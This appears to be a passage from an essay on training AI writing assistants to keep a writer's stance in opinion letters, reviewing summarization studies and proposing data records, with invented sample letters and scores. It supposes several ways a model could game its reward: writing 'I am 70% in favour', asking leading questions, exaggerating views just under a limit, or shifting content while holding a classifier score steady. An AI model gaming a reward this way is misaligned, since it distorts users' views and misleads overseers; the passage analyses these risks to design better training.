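P^3SUM's summaries matched the article's label 54% to 55% of the time across three collections, compared with 34%, 40% and 52% without the classifier's guidance. Nearly half the guided summaries still had the wrong label, even though the same classifier both guided and graded them. Telling other models to preserve the perspective had mixed effects. The instruction raised Llama 2's success rate from 43% to 52% on one collection and lowered it from 42% to 40% on another.

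Three labels are also too coarse to describe the stance of a letter. A summary of the resident's argument could keep the same label while leaving out the carers, the condition about bus money and the word "probably".

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) used a more detailed standard, measuring whether a summary of one political side's articles includes that side's key points (coverage) and leaves out points the side didn't make (faithfulness). The resident's letter has four key points: the air, the buses, the worry about carers and the condition about the money. A rewrite that keeps the air and the buses and adds the council's finances would score 2/4 on coverage and 2/3 on faithfulness, because two of its three points are in the letter.

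To test automatic measures of faithfulness, the researchers built 370 summaries with known mixtures of correct, opposing and reversed points. A language model's scores had the highest correlation with the true scores, at 0.71. But the model picked the more faithful of two summaries only 54% of the time, while AlignScore, a specialised consistency model, did so 77% of the time. Reranking depends on choosing between summaries, so a good correlation isn't enough to show that a measure is suitable for reranking.

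Prompting methods improved the summaries only slightly. Generating nine candidates and keeping the best worked better, and training the model on preferences derived from this selection worked better still, particularly for faithfulness. The same training might let a model write opinion letters without the slow step of generating and ranking several candidates, as long as the scores used for the selection are sound.

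### A baseline from before any suggestion

The remaining proposals are about what to record when collecting training data. Nobody seems to have shown yet that these proposals preserve stance, and the sample records are invented. In the simplest proposal, the resident answers a few questions before seeing any AI text, and readers later try to guess those answers from each letter.

| Item | Record |
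|---|---|
| Resident's view beforehand | 70 out of 100 in favour; would not support the charge if the money went elsewhere |
| Notes for the model | Air bad, buses stuck, what about carers, money must go to buses |
| Letter A | "We must charge drivers at rush hour. The air on Mill Street is a danger to us all." |
| Letter B | "I'd support a rush-hour charge if the money went to the buses, though I worry about carers." |
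| Resident's choice | A |
| Readers' guesses from A | 92 in favour; would support it wherever the money went |
| Readers' guesses from B | 72 in favour; would not support it if the money went elsewhere |
| Training label for stance | B is better than A |

Ordinary preference data would contain only the resident's choice, so training on it would reward the exaggerated letter. This record corrects that and also covers cases where an AI suggestion persuades the writer, who then approves it.

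A model rewarded when readers can guess the writer's recorded stance could learn to write absurd sentences such as "I am 70% in favour", because they make the number easier to guess. If the assistant also collected the baseline, it could learn to ask leading questions such as "Do you agree that children deserve clean air?", because the answers would be easier to match. People should therefore write the questions in advance. Readers also need a "can't tell" option, which should count as correct when the writer's notes don't settle the answer. Otherwise the model would learn to invent conditions for a writer because other writers often have them.

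### Matched drafts on both sides

Developers could also train on the matched drafts proposed earlier for testing, which show whether a model favours one side of a question.

| Draft | Stance before | Stance after editing |
|---|---|---|
| "I think we should probably charge drivers, though I worry about carers." | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "I think we probably shouldn't charge drivers, though I worry about the air." | 0.30 | 0.40 |

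The first edit looks like harmless firming-up until one sees the second. Redirection (D) is +0.10 and amplification (A) is zero. A training penalty could add up the sizes of D and A over a batch of such pairs. By a convenient piece of arithmetic, this sum equals the larger of the two sides' average shifts:

|D| + |A| = max(|b+|, |b−|)

The penalty is therefore zero only if neither side moves on average. Individual shifts could still cancel out, so the penalty also has to include the mean absolute shift. A model that returned every draft unchanged would satisfy both conditions but be useless as an editor.

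The classifier that supplies the scores is another weak point. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes a system that rewrites posts to change a stance classifier's label while keeping their content. A model trained against a classifier could learn to do the opposite, changing the content while keeping the score steady. Human readers, or at least a classifier not used in training, should score a sample of the results.

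### Undecided drafts

Records from people who haven't decided would target two failures, which are picking a side for the writer and replacing the writer's own doubts with a generic overview. Suppose a resident rates the charge at 50, gives equal weight to clean air and to night nurses' costs, and writes, "My sister drives home from the hospital at seven, and my son has asthma. I don't know what to do about this charge." The developer could collect three rewrites and rank them:

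1. "My sister drives home from her hospital shift at seven and my son has asthma, so I honestly don't know where I stand on this charge."
2. "The proposed charge has both benefits and drawbacks, and reasonable people disagree."
3. "As the parent of a child with asthma, I believe the charge is overdue."

A stance score alone can't distinguish the first two, so the ranking also needs a check that the sister and the son are still there and that neither settles the question.

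Too many records like this could teach a model to make everyone sound undecided. The risk is greatest when a writer has made up their mind but still hedges, as the resident who wrote the original letter does. The data should include pairs of similar statements, such as "I worry about carers, and I don't know what to do" and "I worry about carers, but I'd still do it", because a model that learns to react to the word "worry" will get one of them wrong.

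When a writer is undecided, the best inline suggestion may be none. A training record could mark silence as correct until the writer commits to a side, but the developer would have to limit the reward for silence, because a model that never makes suggestions would receive it every time.

### Separate scores for stance and quality

When raters give one overall verdict, a polished draft can score well even if it distorts the writer's opinion. Recording separate scores for polish and for preserving the writer's opinion makes such distortion visible, as in these three versions of one letter.

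| Version | Quality (0–10) | Distance from the writer's stance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 9 | 20 |
| Faithful and polished | 7 | 3 |
| Original with spelling corrected | 5 | 0 |

The choice of letter also depends on how the developer combines the scores. If the developer subtracts 0.05 quality points for each point of distance, the exaggerated letter wins with 8.0, against 6.85 and 5.0 for the other two. Subtracting 0.2 per point makes the faithful and polished letter win with 6.4, but an exaggerated letter with a high enough quality score could still beat it. To prevent this, the developer could reject every letter more than 5 points away and choose the best-written of the rest.

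Under a firm limit on how far a letter's stance can shift, training would probably push the model close to that limit. If readers find slightly stronger letters better written, the model will learn to exaggerate everyone's view by just under 5 points. The matched drafts would show this small, consistent exaggeration, and a developer could respond by setting a tighter limit on the average shift than on the shift in any single letter.

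The scores may not be independent, because the same readers in the UK experiment judged clarity, confidence and extremity, and an impressive paragraph may have raised their ratings on all three. To separate the scores, one group could judge quality without seeing the writer's original view, while another compares each letter with that view and ignores how well it is written. Quality raters would still need clear instructions not to reward certainty, or training on their scores would bring the exaggeration back.

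The data from the UK experiment would be an easy place to begin because they already include a baseline for each writer and readers' separate scores for stance and clarity. A researcher could train one copy of a model on the writers' choices and another on the stance and clarity scores, then test both with new writers. If the second copy preserved stance better and people liked it about as much as the first, the ten-point drop in preference under reranking would seem to result from the reranking method rather than from preserving stance accurately.
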